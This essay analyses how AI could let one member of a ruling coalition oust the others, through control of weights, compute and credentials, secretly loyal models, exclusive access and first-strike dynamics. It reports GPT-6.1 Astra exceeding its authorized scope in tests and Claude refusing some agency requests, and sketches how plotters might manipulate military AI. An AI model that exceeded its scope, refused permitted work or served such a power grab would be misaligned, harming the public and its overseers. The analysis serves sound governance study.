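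AI can replace people who watch and listen more easily than people who fight, since much of their work consists of going through recordings, messages and images. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of some 16 million. A modern state could search far more conversations with a much smaller staff. AI already performs video surveillance, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and researchers are testing it for lie detection. It is less able to replace informers who hear conversations held away from any phone, and people are still needed to make arrests.

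For a ruling group, surveillance of its own members matters most. If Bulganin's account is right, Beria's ministry collected recordings of other Presidium members. Somebody had to listen to those recordings, and that person could have warned the members. If software transcribed the recordings and sent a summary to one ruler, nobody would be left to warn them. Members who could not tell whether they were under surveillance would find it harder to organize against him, even if their own soldiers were still loyal. This use of AI requires less new technology than any other way it could weaken mutual dependence.

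### Officials

In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with a brigade of troops. Ministry officials would not carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. Davidson mentions a later case in Ghana, where a military government faced so much discontent in the rest of society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the people whose cooperation the officers lacked.

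Much of an official's work is reading files and applying rules to them. AI can already do parts of this, such as analyzing legal documents and drafting contracts. But no government runs a whole ministry without staff, and officials also bring local knowledge and use some discretion about when to enforce a rule. If AI had run the ministries and the central bank in 1920, Kapp's success would have depended largely on whose instructions the payment system accepted.

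AI might also make resigning in protest helpful to a ruler. In the past, mass resignations could paralyze a ministry, but where software could do the work, they would remove objectors without the ruler having to fire them. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a president orders government AI systems to put his directives first, and some officials resign. He goes ahead and replaces human staff with AI.

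*Gradual Disempowerment* observes that even basic functions such as tax collection depend on most people complying without constant coercion. A ruler who replaced his tax office with AI could detect more evasion, but he would still need people to accept the tax or police to collect it.

Loyal officials and soldiers also need reasons to help. Davidson says that a leader who wants to concentrate power usually has to offer supporters an ideology or some plausible justification. This limits what the leader can ask of them. A member of a ruling group who wanted to expel his colleagues would have to explain to hundreds of people why those colleagues were traitors, and some might ask for evidence. He would not have to explain this to AI systems that followed his orders.

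### Advisers

Human advisers can resign, leak a plan or talk a ruler out of it. A plotter who wants good advice from people has to tell at least one of them his plan. AI could draw up the plan without involving anyone who might give him away. But an AI system may store its conversations on servers that somebody else runs, so a careless plotter might leave more evidence than he would by talking privately with a friend.

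Davidson said in 2025 that AI's ability to persuade impressed him more than its ability to plan. He recalled a study in which AI comments in a Reddit debating forum did better than almost all human comments. He expected strategic planning to come later than skills like coding, because the results of political plans take a long time to appear and are hard to use in training.

Automating advisers would probably do little to weaken mutual dependence directly. Most advisers, like the ministers described earlier, have no followers and keep their positions only as long as the ruler wants them. But better advice could help one coalition member outmaneuver the others if the others could not get similarly good advice.

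### Workers

Workers can deprive a government of money. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut production to a fraction of its usual level, which helped bring down the shah. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labor, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Modern economies are still very far from running without workers.

A general strike threatens a whole regime, so workers' power protects one member of a ruling group from another only if a member can call the strike or end it. Tomsky had such a position in the Soviet trade unions, but it did not save him. Replacing workers with AI would matter more for collegial rule where a member owed his seat to a union or an industry.

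AI could also create new people for a ruler to fear. If AI produced a large part of the country's income, more tax revenue would come from AI systems and their profits. A ruler who once depended on millions of taxpayers might then depend on the owners of a few companies, who could coordinate much more easily.

Automation may be difficult to reverse. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and employers will stop paying to train them. A minister who regretted replacing his staff with AI might find after ten years that nobody remembered how to do their work.

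### The people who run the AI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, was a director who had voted to dismiss him. By November 22, Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

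The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it needed the employees. OpenAI had little value without them, and they could plausibly have continued their research at Microsoft. Pressure from Microsoft and other investors also contributed, and many employees stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis put at risk. Still, the board probably would not have given in so quickly if the staff had been willing to stay.

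The employees used their leverage to protect a leader from the body meant to be able to remove him. Loyal troops can do the same for a general. A leader's need for human staff therefore does not always favor collegial rule, and automating their jobs could make a leader either safer or more vulnerable.

AI companies have started to automate this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure, and people still supervise the work Claude leads. The figure does not mean the company could do without 26% of its researchers. If all its researchers left, Claude would still run, but Anthropic would lose the people who set its goals, check its results and decide what to do when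 something goes wrong.

If a company's AI could do all the research and its staff threatened to quit, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the board could let them go. A rival would also have less reason to hire them, because it could spend the money on computing power. The outcome of the dispute would then depend on whether the board or the chief executive controlled the AI systems. Forethought considers a case in which even fewer people have control, because the human researchers have gone and only a few senior leaders still have access to the most capable models. Perhaps nobody else would even know how capable those models were.

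Between these two situations, the remaining employees could become more powerful for a time. A company with 20 indispensable researchers can lose them all at once, but it can also offer each of them a fortune to stay, which OpenAI could not easily have done for 770 people.

### Whether AI would obey

A ruler gains little by replacing people with AI systems that do not follow his orders. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said this year that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

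This is a good reason to doubt that a ruler could safely replace his soldiers with AI in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the future, since developers are trying to fix the problem. A company deciding whether to release a product to the public may also set a higher standard than a general who expects his colleagues to arrest him soon. The general would compare the AI with his human soldiers, who might also disobey.

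Unreliable AI would protect a ruler's colleagues only if it disobeyed the particular order that threatened them. A human officer might refuse to arrest a minister because the order is illegal or because he thinks the plot will fail. An AI system that exceeds its authorized scope might arrest the minister and then do something else that nobody wanted.

They might still benefit if the plotter knew that his AI was unreliable. Davidson says that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. If he wrongly thought it was loyal, the fault would not deter him, and he might use the AI to stage a successful coup and later lose power to it.

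Copies of the same model may also fail together. Suppose a takeover needs ten units to obey, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If the units are human and decide independently, all ten obey only about 60% of the time. If they are copies of one model, they will probably all obey or all fail, so the chance stays close to 95%. The difference may be smaller in practice, because real soldiers watch what the others do and so don't decide independently. The plotter would also face a new risk, because his colleagues could stop his whole force at once if they found one way to make the model refuse.

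### When a few people are still needed

In the example at the start, the police chief owes his seat partly to the officers who obey him. Suppose he has 10,000 officers and AI takes over the work of 9,500. If the remaining 500 do something essential that neither AI nor anyone else can do, they can still bring the police to a halt, and the chief keeps his veto. If the general can manage without them, the chief loses it, even though he still has 500 officers. The percentage of jobs AI has taken over is therefore a poor measure of how much leverage remains.

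Five hundred people can agree on a strike more easily than 10,000 can, which helps a small group use its veto. But if the AI cost almost nothing, the general could divide the former payroll for 10,000 among the remaining 500, offering each of them 20 times as much to work for him. He could also train 500 substitutes in secret, which would be difficult with 10,000. So the chief's position might weaken well before AI could do all the work.

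Timing matters too. Some people can stop a takeover while it is happening, and others can only make it hard for the winner to rule afterwards. These are rough guesses for a state that has automated most of its security forces and administration:

| Who refuses to work | When the ruler would feel it |
|---|---|
| Remaining soldiers or drone operators | Within hours |
| Staff who keep power and data centers running | Within days or weeks |
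| Officials who approve salaries | At the next payday |
| Crews who repair robots | Over weeks or months |
| Engineers at chip plants | After a year or more, as existing chips fail or become outdated |

A ruler's need for physical workers is a stronger objection to the claim that he could rule forever without human help than to the claim that he could remove the rest of the group. If a general needs only one day to arrest his colleagues, he can ignore a strike at a chip plant. He would have to end the strike to rule for ten years, but by then his colleagues would be in prison. In most countries, the ruler would also depend on chip engineers abroad. That dependence gives power to a foreign government or company, and helps a colleague only if that colleague controls the chip supply.

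People who are hard to replace do not always have much influence, as the engineer with guards at his door showed. The Ukrainian politician Mykhailo Fedorov started the country's "Army of Drones" program and became defense minister, but President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him in July 2026 after he quarreled with General Oleksandr Syrskyi over how far the army should rely on robots. Thousands of people protested for weeks, but Fedorov did not get the ministry back, and in September he announced a private initiative to build an "Army of Robots", as The Indian Express reports. Ukraine kept flying drones without him. Ukraine is not an autocracy, and Fedorov did not build the drones himself, so the case is limited evidence, but it suggests that a ruler can badly need a technology and still dismiss the person most closely associated with it.

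The specialists who maintain a ruler's AI could be in a stronger position than Fedorov or the grid engineer, because they might be able to turn the ruler's weapons against him. Asked on AXRP whether arms manufacturers had ever used their products to stage a coup, Davidson said he knew of no case. He explained that a manufacturer needs soldiers to use its weapons, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire because armies buy from more than one. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and Davidson thinks the most powerful AI might eventually come from only one, two or three companies.

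New specialists could therefore replace the generals and police chiefs as the people a ruler has to consult. If three specialists ran separate systems and each could stop the others, the ruling group might stay collegial with different members. A single specialist who ran every system would be more dangerous to the ruler than any general had been, and the ruler would have good reason to learn to control the systems himself.

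## Whether control of AI systems can be divided among rulers

A ruler who learned to control AI systems himself would not necessarily gain an advantage over his colleagues, because they could do the same. Suppose three rulers command half, a quarter and a quarter of a country's armed force, so that the second and third together can match the first. If all three replace their soldiers with machines ten times as strong, the first still commands half, and the other two together can still match him.

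Machines make force easier to transfer. To take over the police, a general once had to win over or replace thousands of officers, and Stalin needed years to do this with party officials. If the police are machines that obey whoever has the right password, a general who commands half the country's force and obtains the password will command three quarters of it within hours. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that control of the systems would be centralized enough for one member to take it. To preserve the balance of power among themselves, the rulers would have to divide control at the start and then stop it from changing hands.

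### The parts of control

Control of an AI system has at least six parts, and different people can hold them.

| Part | Can rulers split it? | Can they require joint approval? | Who could override the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each can have a full copy | Yes, until someone makes a private copy | Whoever controls the chips |
| Compute | Yes, by data center | Yes, but whoever occupies the building may ignore it | Whoever can cut the power or storm the site |
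| Power to retrain | Yes, if each has weights, chips and engineers | Yes, for a shared model | Whoever decides which version to install |
| Order of command in the specification | Only with separate models | Yes, with a rule that several rulers must agree | Whoever can retrain the model |
| Access credentials | Yes, system by system | Yes, fairly easily | The administrator who issues and cancels them |
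| Sites and weapons | Yes, by service or region | Only with technical locks | Whoever has stronger forces nearby |

An AI model's weights are a file, so unlike an army, three rulers can each have all of it. But a ruler with a tenth of his colleague's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the model at once, so having the same weights doesn't make the rulers equal.

The order of command, meaning whose instructions take priority, is the hardest part of control to divide, because a single model has one set of priorities. If three rulers share a model, its specification can put one of them first or include a rule such as "obey any two of the three". That rule protects the rulers only as long as none of them can retrain the model alone. They could instead train three models, each loyal to a different ruler, but then they would no longer share a system.

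Several of these parts are more useful for stopping the systems than for directing them. A police chief whose men guard the data center can cut its power, but he cannot make the general's drones obey him. This gives the chief a veto if the general needs the drones, but the veto is worth little if the general has a second data center or still has human troops.

No part of the control over an AI system overrides all the others, so in a crisis a lot would depend on how quickly each could be used. An administrator can cancel a password in seconds, while troops may need hours to reach and take a building, and retraining a large model could take days or months. A ruler who controlled the credentials might therefore lock his colleagues out before their troops arrived. A colleague whose only power was a vote on the next version of the model would be too late to stop him.

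### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic fought over who could set limits on a military AI system. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

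Anthropic and the department each controlled different aspects of the model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplied the model to the department or its main contractor, after which it could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its limits on use were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. But Anthropic could still train a successor, and the department could update Claude only by replacing the old model with a new one.

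Anthropic's training could also affect what the model would do, regardless of what the contract allowed. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He told the company that his department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive defense systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without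 the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, though he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out.

A department memorandum justified the label by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use. On August 27, it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

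In a separate case under a different statute, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses it considered necessary and authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A company that cannot alter an installed model can still change the design of the next one, so the courts' views of the technology differ less than their rulings do. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the court probably would.

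A ruler who provided his colleagues with their AI might be in a position similar to Anthropic's, although Anthropic is a supplier rather than a member of a ruling coalition, and few coalitions operate under courts that can rule against them. The ruler could not stop his colleagues from using the copies they already had. His leverage would come from his control over the next version, and it would shrink if they could get an equally good model elsewhere. Hegseth claimed that the department could get one, but other suppliers were apparently not perfect substitutes. Within weeks of the ban, the White House was discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company, and news reports that the court cites described the National Security Agency as already deploying it.

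The department's worry about hidden behavior would also apply to rulers who buy AI from one another. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". A ruler can have the weights, the chips and the passwords and still not know whom the model would obey if he and his colleagues gave it conflicting orders.

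### An army compared with a fleet of copies

An army whose commanders quarrel may split or stay in its barracks. Copies of one AI model share their dispositions, so they are more likely to all obey or all refuse. This helps a plotter who needs every unit to obey, as in the earlier example of ten units. If he needs only a majority, whether this helps him depends on how much support he has.

Suppose a general needs 600 of 1,000 units to follow him against his colleagues, and each unit is as likely to follow as to refuse. If the units are soldiers who decide independently, his chance of getting 600 is less than one in a billion. If they are copies of one model that all decide the same way, his chance is even. Now suppose each unit has a 70% chance of following. He would almost certainly get 600 independent soldiers, but the copies would all refuse three times in ten. Copies therefore improve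 his chances if his support is weak and reduce them if it is strong.

The same similarity would make it harder for rulers to find help against one of their own. When a marshal refused to arrest Beria, the plotters asked a general, and he agreed. If both had been copies of one model, the second would very likely have refused too. A better argument might persuade one copy, and it might then persuade every other copy. Forethought suggests that a leader with a lot of computing power could search for legal or moral justifications that military AI systems would accept, including loopholes that human officers would not take seriously.

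A plotter could also try to find out in advance what the machines would do. Sounding out officers is dangerous, because any of them may report the conversation. A ruler with a private copy of the army's model could test hypothetical orders on it without alerting anyone. Forethought thinks militaries are unlikely to train their systems specifically on coups, so there may be nobody who knows beforehand how the systems would act in one. A plotter who could reliably predict their behavior would run much less risk. But if all the rulers had the model, the others could run the same tests and might discover the danger before he acted.

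Copies of an AI system do not always act together, because they can receive different information. One copy might be told that the ruling council had approved an arrest, while another was told that the council had forbidden it. Current AI systems usually have less information about their circumstances than a human officer would, and they are easier to fool. A ruler who controlled their messages could therefore get them to follow orders they would have refused if they had been given the facts.

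Rulers could recover some of the variety of a human army by using AI models from different developers. This would also protect them against hackers. If most military machines run the same software, an attacker may be able to use a single flaw to disable or seize most of them at once, whereas a plotter who blackmails one officer does not gain control of the others.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

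Rulers who formally divide control may still lose it to one person. Forethought, writing mainly about democracies, describes three ways this could happen.

*Singular loyalty* depends on the specification, and a leader can pursue it openly. In one hypothetical scenario, a country facing the threat of war quickly replaces soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander in chief. Their developers train them to follow both him and the law but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. The leader does not need to be planning a coup when he makes this demand, and it may sound reasonable.

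A rule that AI must obey the law would help less in an autocracy whose leader can change the law by decree. His colleagues would need the AI systems' specification to include their own procedure, such as a majority vote of the council, and a way for the systems to check that a vote took place. Because the leader has to ask openly for systems loyal to him alone, his colleagues would at least have a chance to object before the systems were in use.

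Rulers would get no such warning of *secret loyalty*, in which an AI appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Three rulers could each own a separate fleet, with its own passwords and data center, and all three could be loyal to the same person, who might not be one of the rulers. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, though an official or a foreign government might also try.

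No AI system is known to have a secret loyalty of this kind. Researchers have trained models that conceal their aims, but in April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover. It thought that secretly giving a prominent system such a loyalty would be very difficult at the time, but expected this to become easier once AI did most AI research and fewer people watched the process. Detection methods may also improve, so it is unclear whether secret loyalties will become easier or harder to catch.

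*Exclusive access* could let one ruler dominate the others even if the army and police used no AI. A ruler who alone could use the best models for hacking, weapons design and political strategy might outmaneuver his colleagues or take over their machines. Separate fleets would offer little protection if he could break into all of them. Exclusive access would also make the other two routes easier. His AI advisers could help him argue for singular loyalty, and his colleagues' weaker tools might fail to detect a secret loyalty.

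### One project, rival developers or separate systems

A government could put all advanced AI development into one national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make an American version safer, without taking a position on whether to have one. It proposes a board of technical experts with power from Congress to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for the systems. Both leaders and technical staff could start an emergency pause, and the project would prepare a plan for attempted power grabs from within.

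In a ruling coalition with no independent court or legislature, the board could block a training run only if its members were willing and able to act against a leader who ignored its decision. The Politburo's rules failed against Stalin because it lacked such members. A single project also leaves few outsiders with the skill to inspect its systems. If the army, the police and the ministries all rely on the project, one fault or one disloyal director can affect them all. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to reserve scarce computing power for the project, effectively banning the largest training runs elsewhere. Lawyers dispute whether he could do this without Congress or the courts.

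With several rival developers, each ruler could buy from a different one and hire one company's engineers to examine another's product. This may not last. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall, because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects, and the first company to automate AI research may get far ahead of the rest. Forethought acknowledges that the number has recently risen. In one data set of the most expensive models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that.

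Separate systems for the army, police and ministries would come closest to the arrangement that restrained Pinochet, whose colleagues each commanded their own service. Buying the systems from different contractors would not be enough to separate them. Forethought points out that many defense contractors might use the leading company's AI to design their products to stay competitive. A hidden loyalty or flaw in that AI could then spread to systems that looked independent. The systems would also have different strengths, since the ministries' software could stop salary payments but could not defend a building.

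Even if rulers divided armed machines equally, each might still have enough to attack the others. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but its examples suggest that a very small force can be enough. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because other forces did not intervene, and separately controlled fleets of machines might not intervene either. If a general arrested the police chief and the police machines kept waiting for the chief's order, his share of the machines would not help him.

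### Whether a lead of a few months matters

Rulers who rely on different developers will rarely have equally good AI. A ruler whose colleagues cut him off from the best closed models could still download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on his own chips. Nobody could cancel his access. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models therefore gives some idea of how far behind he would fall. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of capabilities, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

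The lag is longer for some skills a plotter would want, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found the gap almost twice as large on the private ones. Applying the same correction to Epoch's average lag would raise it from four months to nearly eight. However, the analysis notes that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

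For many purposes, a lag of this length would hardly matter. Software that pays salaries correctly keeps working even if a rival has something better. A ruler who uses machines to guard a building can make up for somewhat worse AI with more machines or thicker walls. A small lead can matter more in hacking, because the attacker may need to find only one flaw the defender missed.

How much a four-month lag matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a ruler four months behind would have something like GPT-2 while a rival had something like ChatGPT, which came out roughly three years later. AI research is not yet fully automated, and the estimate is one researcher's judgment, so it is a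 reason to expect that the lag could become dangerous, but not evidence that it already is.

A ruler who has fallen behind in AI can catch up if he has time. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching today's best model two years from now would take about a ninth as much computing power. A stolen copy of the model's weights would close the gap at once. Neither would protect a ruler if a colleague with a better model moved against him before he caught up.

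At present, a ruler whose colleagues cut off his access to the best models could download published weights that are a fairly good replacement, but he would still need chips to run them. If he had agreed to keep all his computing in a shared data center, and a colleague's troops held it, the weights would be of little use to him. Of the six parts of control, compute is probably the one a cautious ruler should be least willing to pool.

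## When one member would gain from removing the others

The argument's fourth premise is that a ruler who ended up with more AI than his colleagues would gain by excluding them, and that they could not stop him in time. To stop him, they would have to act together, and each would have to consider what his partners might do to him afterwards.

### Who can safely expel whom

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the power can expel everyone else, and its members then divide the country's income in proportion to their power. Members cannot make binding promises not to expel their partners later, so before joining a subgroup, each member checks whether some of his new partners would expel him next. A group is *self-enforcing*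 if no smaller subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing.

Suppose the administrator, the police chief and the general from the opening example have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so expelling anyone takes more than 6, which any two members have together but none has alone. If the general and the police chief expelled the administrator, the police chief's share of the income would rise from a third to four ninths. But the general would then have 5 of the remaining 9 units of power and could expel the police chief too. The police chief foresees this and refuses. In any other pair, the weaker partner would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

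The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Four members of nearly equal power don't hold together, because three of them can safely expel the fourth. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven holds together, because expelling anyone takes at least four members, and it isn't safe to join a group of four, five or six. Acemoglu and his coauthors show that when powers are nearly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing.

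Counting seats is a poor way to judge real juntas. Chile's army was probably stronger than the other three services together, so in the model Pinochet would have ruled alone from the first day, which he did not do in Barros's account. The model assumes that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting. That would be closer to the truth if a ruler could take over his colleagues' machines without a fight.

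### Adding AI to the example

Acemoglu and his coauthors do not discuss AI, so the following figures extend their example and are not their results. Suppose AI adds units of power just as soldiers do.

| AI added | Administrator | Police chief | General | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 5 | All three rule |
| 8 units to each | 11 | 12 | 13 | All three rule |
| 8 units to the general | 3 | 4 | 13 | The general rules alone |
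| 8 units to the administrator | 11 | 4 | 5 | The administrator rules alone |

AI triples the group's total power in the second row, and nothing else changes. In the last two rows it adds much less, but one member ends up with more than half. He doesn't need all eight units to pass half. If nobody else gets any, the general needs more than 2, the police chief more than 4 and the administrator more than 6.

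When several members get some of the AI, the rulers' original forces matter less as the amount of AI grows. If they divide 8 units of AI, the general needs more than 5 to rule alone, and the administrator needs more than 7. If they divide 100 units, the general needs more than 51 and the administrator more than 53. The general's advantage in soldiers then makes almost no difference, and either man can rule alone with slightly more than half of the AI.

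If AI made it easier to defend a ministry or a barracks than to attack one, some rulers could become less safe in the model. Suppose this advantage meant that expelling a member took more than 60% of the group's power, rather than more than half. The general and the police chief together have 75%, so they can expel the administrator. The general then has 56% of the remaining power. Under the old threshold, that was enough to expel the police chief next, so the police chief would not help remove the administrator. Under the new one, it is too little, so the police chief can safely join the general, and the administrator loses his place.

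### When the others can stop a rising member

Suppose a fourth member joins, a minister in charge of AI with a power of 10. The total is now 22, so expelling anyone takes more than 11. The minister is stronger than any of his colleagues, but the administrator, the police chief and the general have 12 units between them. They also form a group that holds together without him, so they can expel him safely. If he teamed up with the general, the two would have 15 of the 22 units and could expel the other two, but he would then have 10 of the remaining 15 and could expel the general as well. He could do the same to any partner, so nobody joins him.

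If his power grows to 13 while the other three still have 12 between them, he has more than half the total and they cannot stop him. They can stop him only before he reaches 12. Going from 10 to 12 takes him four months if he gains half a unit a month, but only two weeks if he gains a unit a week, and a council that meets once a month may not discuss the matter in time.

A weak minister would have been safer. With a power of 2, he could join the administrator and the police chief in expelling the general. The three would hold 9 of the 14 units of power, and their coalition would be stable. In this example, a member with 2 units keeps his seat, a member with 10 loses it, and a member with 13 rules alone. Anyone who expects to become much stronger therefore has a reason to hide it until he is strong enough to rule alone.

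A minister in charge of AI might be able to hide his growing power better than a general can hide a new division. He could run more copies of a model in an existing data center, or he could improve the model itself. AI 2027, a fictional scenario of AI development from the AI Futures Project, says in an appendix that AI advisers could give a leader's competitors advice that seems helpful but secretly serves the leader. If the minister supplied his colleagues' AI advisers, those advisers might tell them there was no cause for alarm.

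The minister's colleagues also have to agree on what happens to his AI after they expel him. In the original model, an expelled member's power disappears. Suppose instead that 6 of the minister's 10 units are machines that anyone with the passwords can command. If the general gets 5 of these and the administrator and the police chief share the sixth, he has 10 units against their 8 and can rule alone. Those two may therefore hesitate to expel the minister. If each of the three took 2 units, their powers would be 5, 6 and 7, and the group would be stable. They could also destroy the machines. Either way, they would need to agree on this before they acted and keep it secret from the minister.

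### Coups as coordination

Adding up each side's power can be misleading, because most soldiers do not fight in a typical coup. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies Ghana's coups, drawing on interviews with people who took part. He argues that coups are mostly problems of coordination, rather than battles that the stronger side wins or elections that the more popular side wins. Many officers have preferences about who governs, but they care more about avoiding a fight inside the army and not being on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters try to make their success look inevitable, which is why they often seize the radio station early.

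Singh also examines the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose failure is hard to explain by military strength. The plotters included the vice president, the prime minister and the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, so on paper they commanded nearly every armed man in the country. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and declared a state of emergency. But the vice president's hands shook at their televised press conference, and that evening the state news showed Boris Yeltsin on top of a tank, calling for resistance. Officers could see that the outcome was still open, and the coup collapsed within three days.

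If AI machines simply carried out their commander's orders, he would not have to convince them that he was winning, so a coup would depend less on this kind of coordination and be more like a battle. The calculation with 3, 4 and 5 would then describe coups better than it does today. If the other members' machines waited for clear instructions during a crisis, the plotter would only need to block those instructions. He could also use AI to send each colleague's officers convincing false messages that the others had already given in.

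AI would also reduce the number of accomplices he needed, making betrayal less likely. If each accomplice independently had a 2% chance of betraying the plot, the chance that none did would be about 67% with 20 accomplices and about 94% with 3. These figures are only a rough guide, because real accomplices influence one another.

Fear of betrayal is one of the main things that stop people from seizing power in AI 2027. In one of its two endings, the US government merges the leading AI companies into a single project, which company executives and government officials run together under the president. Some of them fantasize about taking over the world, but nobody does it. Some are too decent, and others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI systems would. They are also reluctant to deceive the AI safety researchers, as a plot would require, because that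 research may save their own lives. The project has just switched to AI systems that reason in readable English, which makes secret loyalties easier to detect. The would-be plotters wait, and the group later writes rules to stop members from using AI against one another.

Most of these fictional obstacles have plausible real counterparts, but they could disappear. A plotter who can test his AI privately has less reason to fear that it will betray him, and he may need no allies. If he does need them, they may refuse because he could replace them with AI once he had won, which is also why the police chief declines the general's offer.

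### Striking first out of fear

A member who would prefer to keep sharing power may still attack if he thinks a colleague is about to. In AI 2027, both sides can see their own takeover as a defense. The executives tell themselves that the president may soon order the AI systems to be loyal to him personally. "We have to act before he does," they reason. The president worries about leaving such powerful systems in the hands of an unelected executive.

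Suppose a place in the group is worth 10 to a ruler, ruling alone is worth 12, and being removed is worth 0. Whoever strikes first succeeds 70% of the time. Striking is then worth 8.4 on average, so he prefers to wait if he is sure that his colleague will too. But if his colleague strikes first, he has only a 30% chance of keeping his place, so waiting is worth 3. He is therefore better off striking first if he thinks there is more than about a 23% chance that his colleague will strike. His colleague can make the same calculation, so each ruler's suspicion gives the other a reason to be suspicious.

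| Chance that the first strike succeeds | Suspicion at which he strikes, if ruling alone is worth 12 | Suspicion at which he strikes, if ruling alone is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 43% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 0% | 11% |

Small improvements in a first strike make a large difference. A ruler can tolerate quite a lot of doubt about his colleague at 70%, but a rumor may be enough to make him attack at 80%. Even a ruler who gains nothing from ruling alone (last column) will attack if he is frightened enough.

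Dividing AI equally does not remove this danger and can even spread it. Suppose the administrator has a power of 3, the general and the police chief have 4 and 5 between them, and surprise multiplies an attacker's strength by 2.5. The general and the police chief could each defeat the other two by striking first, but the administrator could not, because he would have 7.5 against 9. After each receives 8 units of AI, the administrator could also win, with 27.5 against 25, so his colleagues would have one more person to fear. The group would still count as self-enforcing under the original model, because that model includes no advantage for whoever moves first.

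The size of that advantage is uncertain. A cyberattack that disabled every rival system at once would make it very large. Going first would have little point if each ruler had backup systems that could strike back even after a successful attack. The figures also leave out what a failed attacker would lose besides his place, and what he could learn by asking. Rulers who could reliably inspect one another's preparations would have less reason to act on a rumor.

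### Drifting into one-person rule

The coalition model takes each member's power as given. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) instead models rivals who decide how much power to build. Power can mean arms, money or political connections. It decays without upkeep, and building it fast costs disproportionately more than building it slowly. The rivals repeatedly fight over the country's resources, and each one's chance of winning depends on how far he is ahead of or behind the others.

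A rival gains most from extra power when the contest is close. In the model, the gain is λp(1 − p), where p is his current chance of winning and λ measures how strongly power, rather than luck, decides the outcome. The gain is largest when p is one half and near zero when he is almost sure to win or lose. Closely matched rivals therefore keep pushing one another to build more power, while a rival who has fallen far behind tends to give up.

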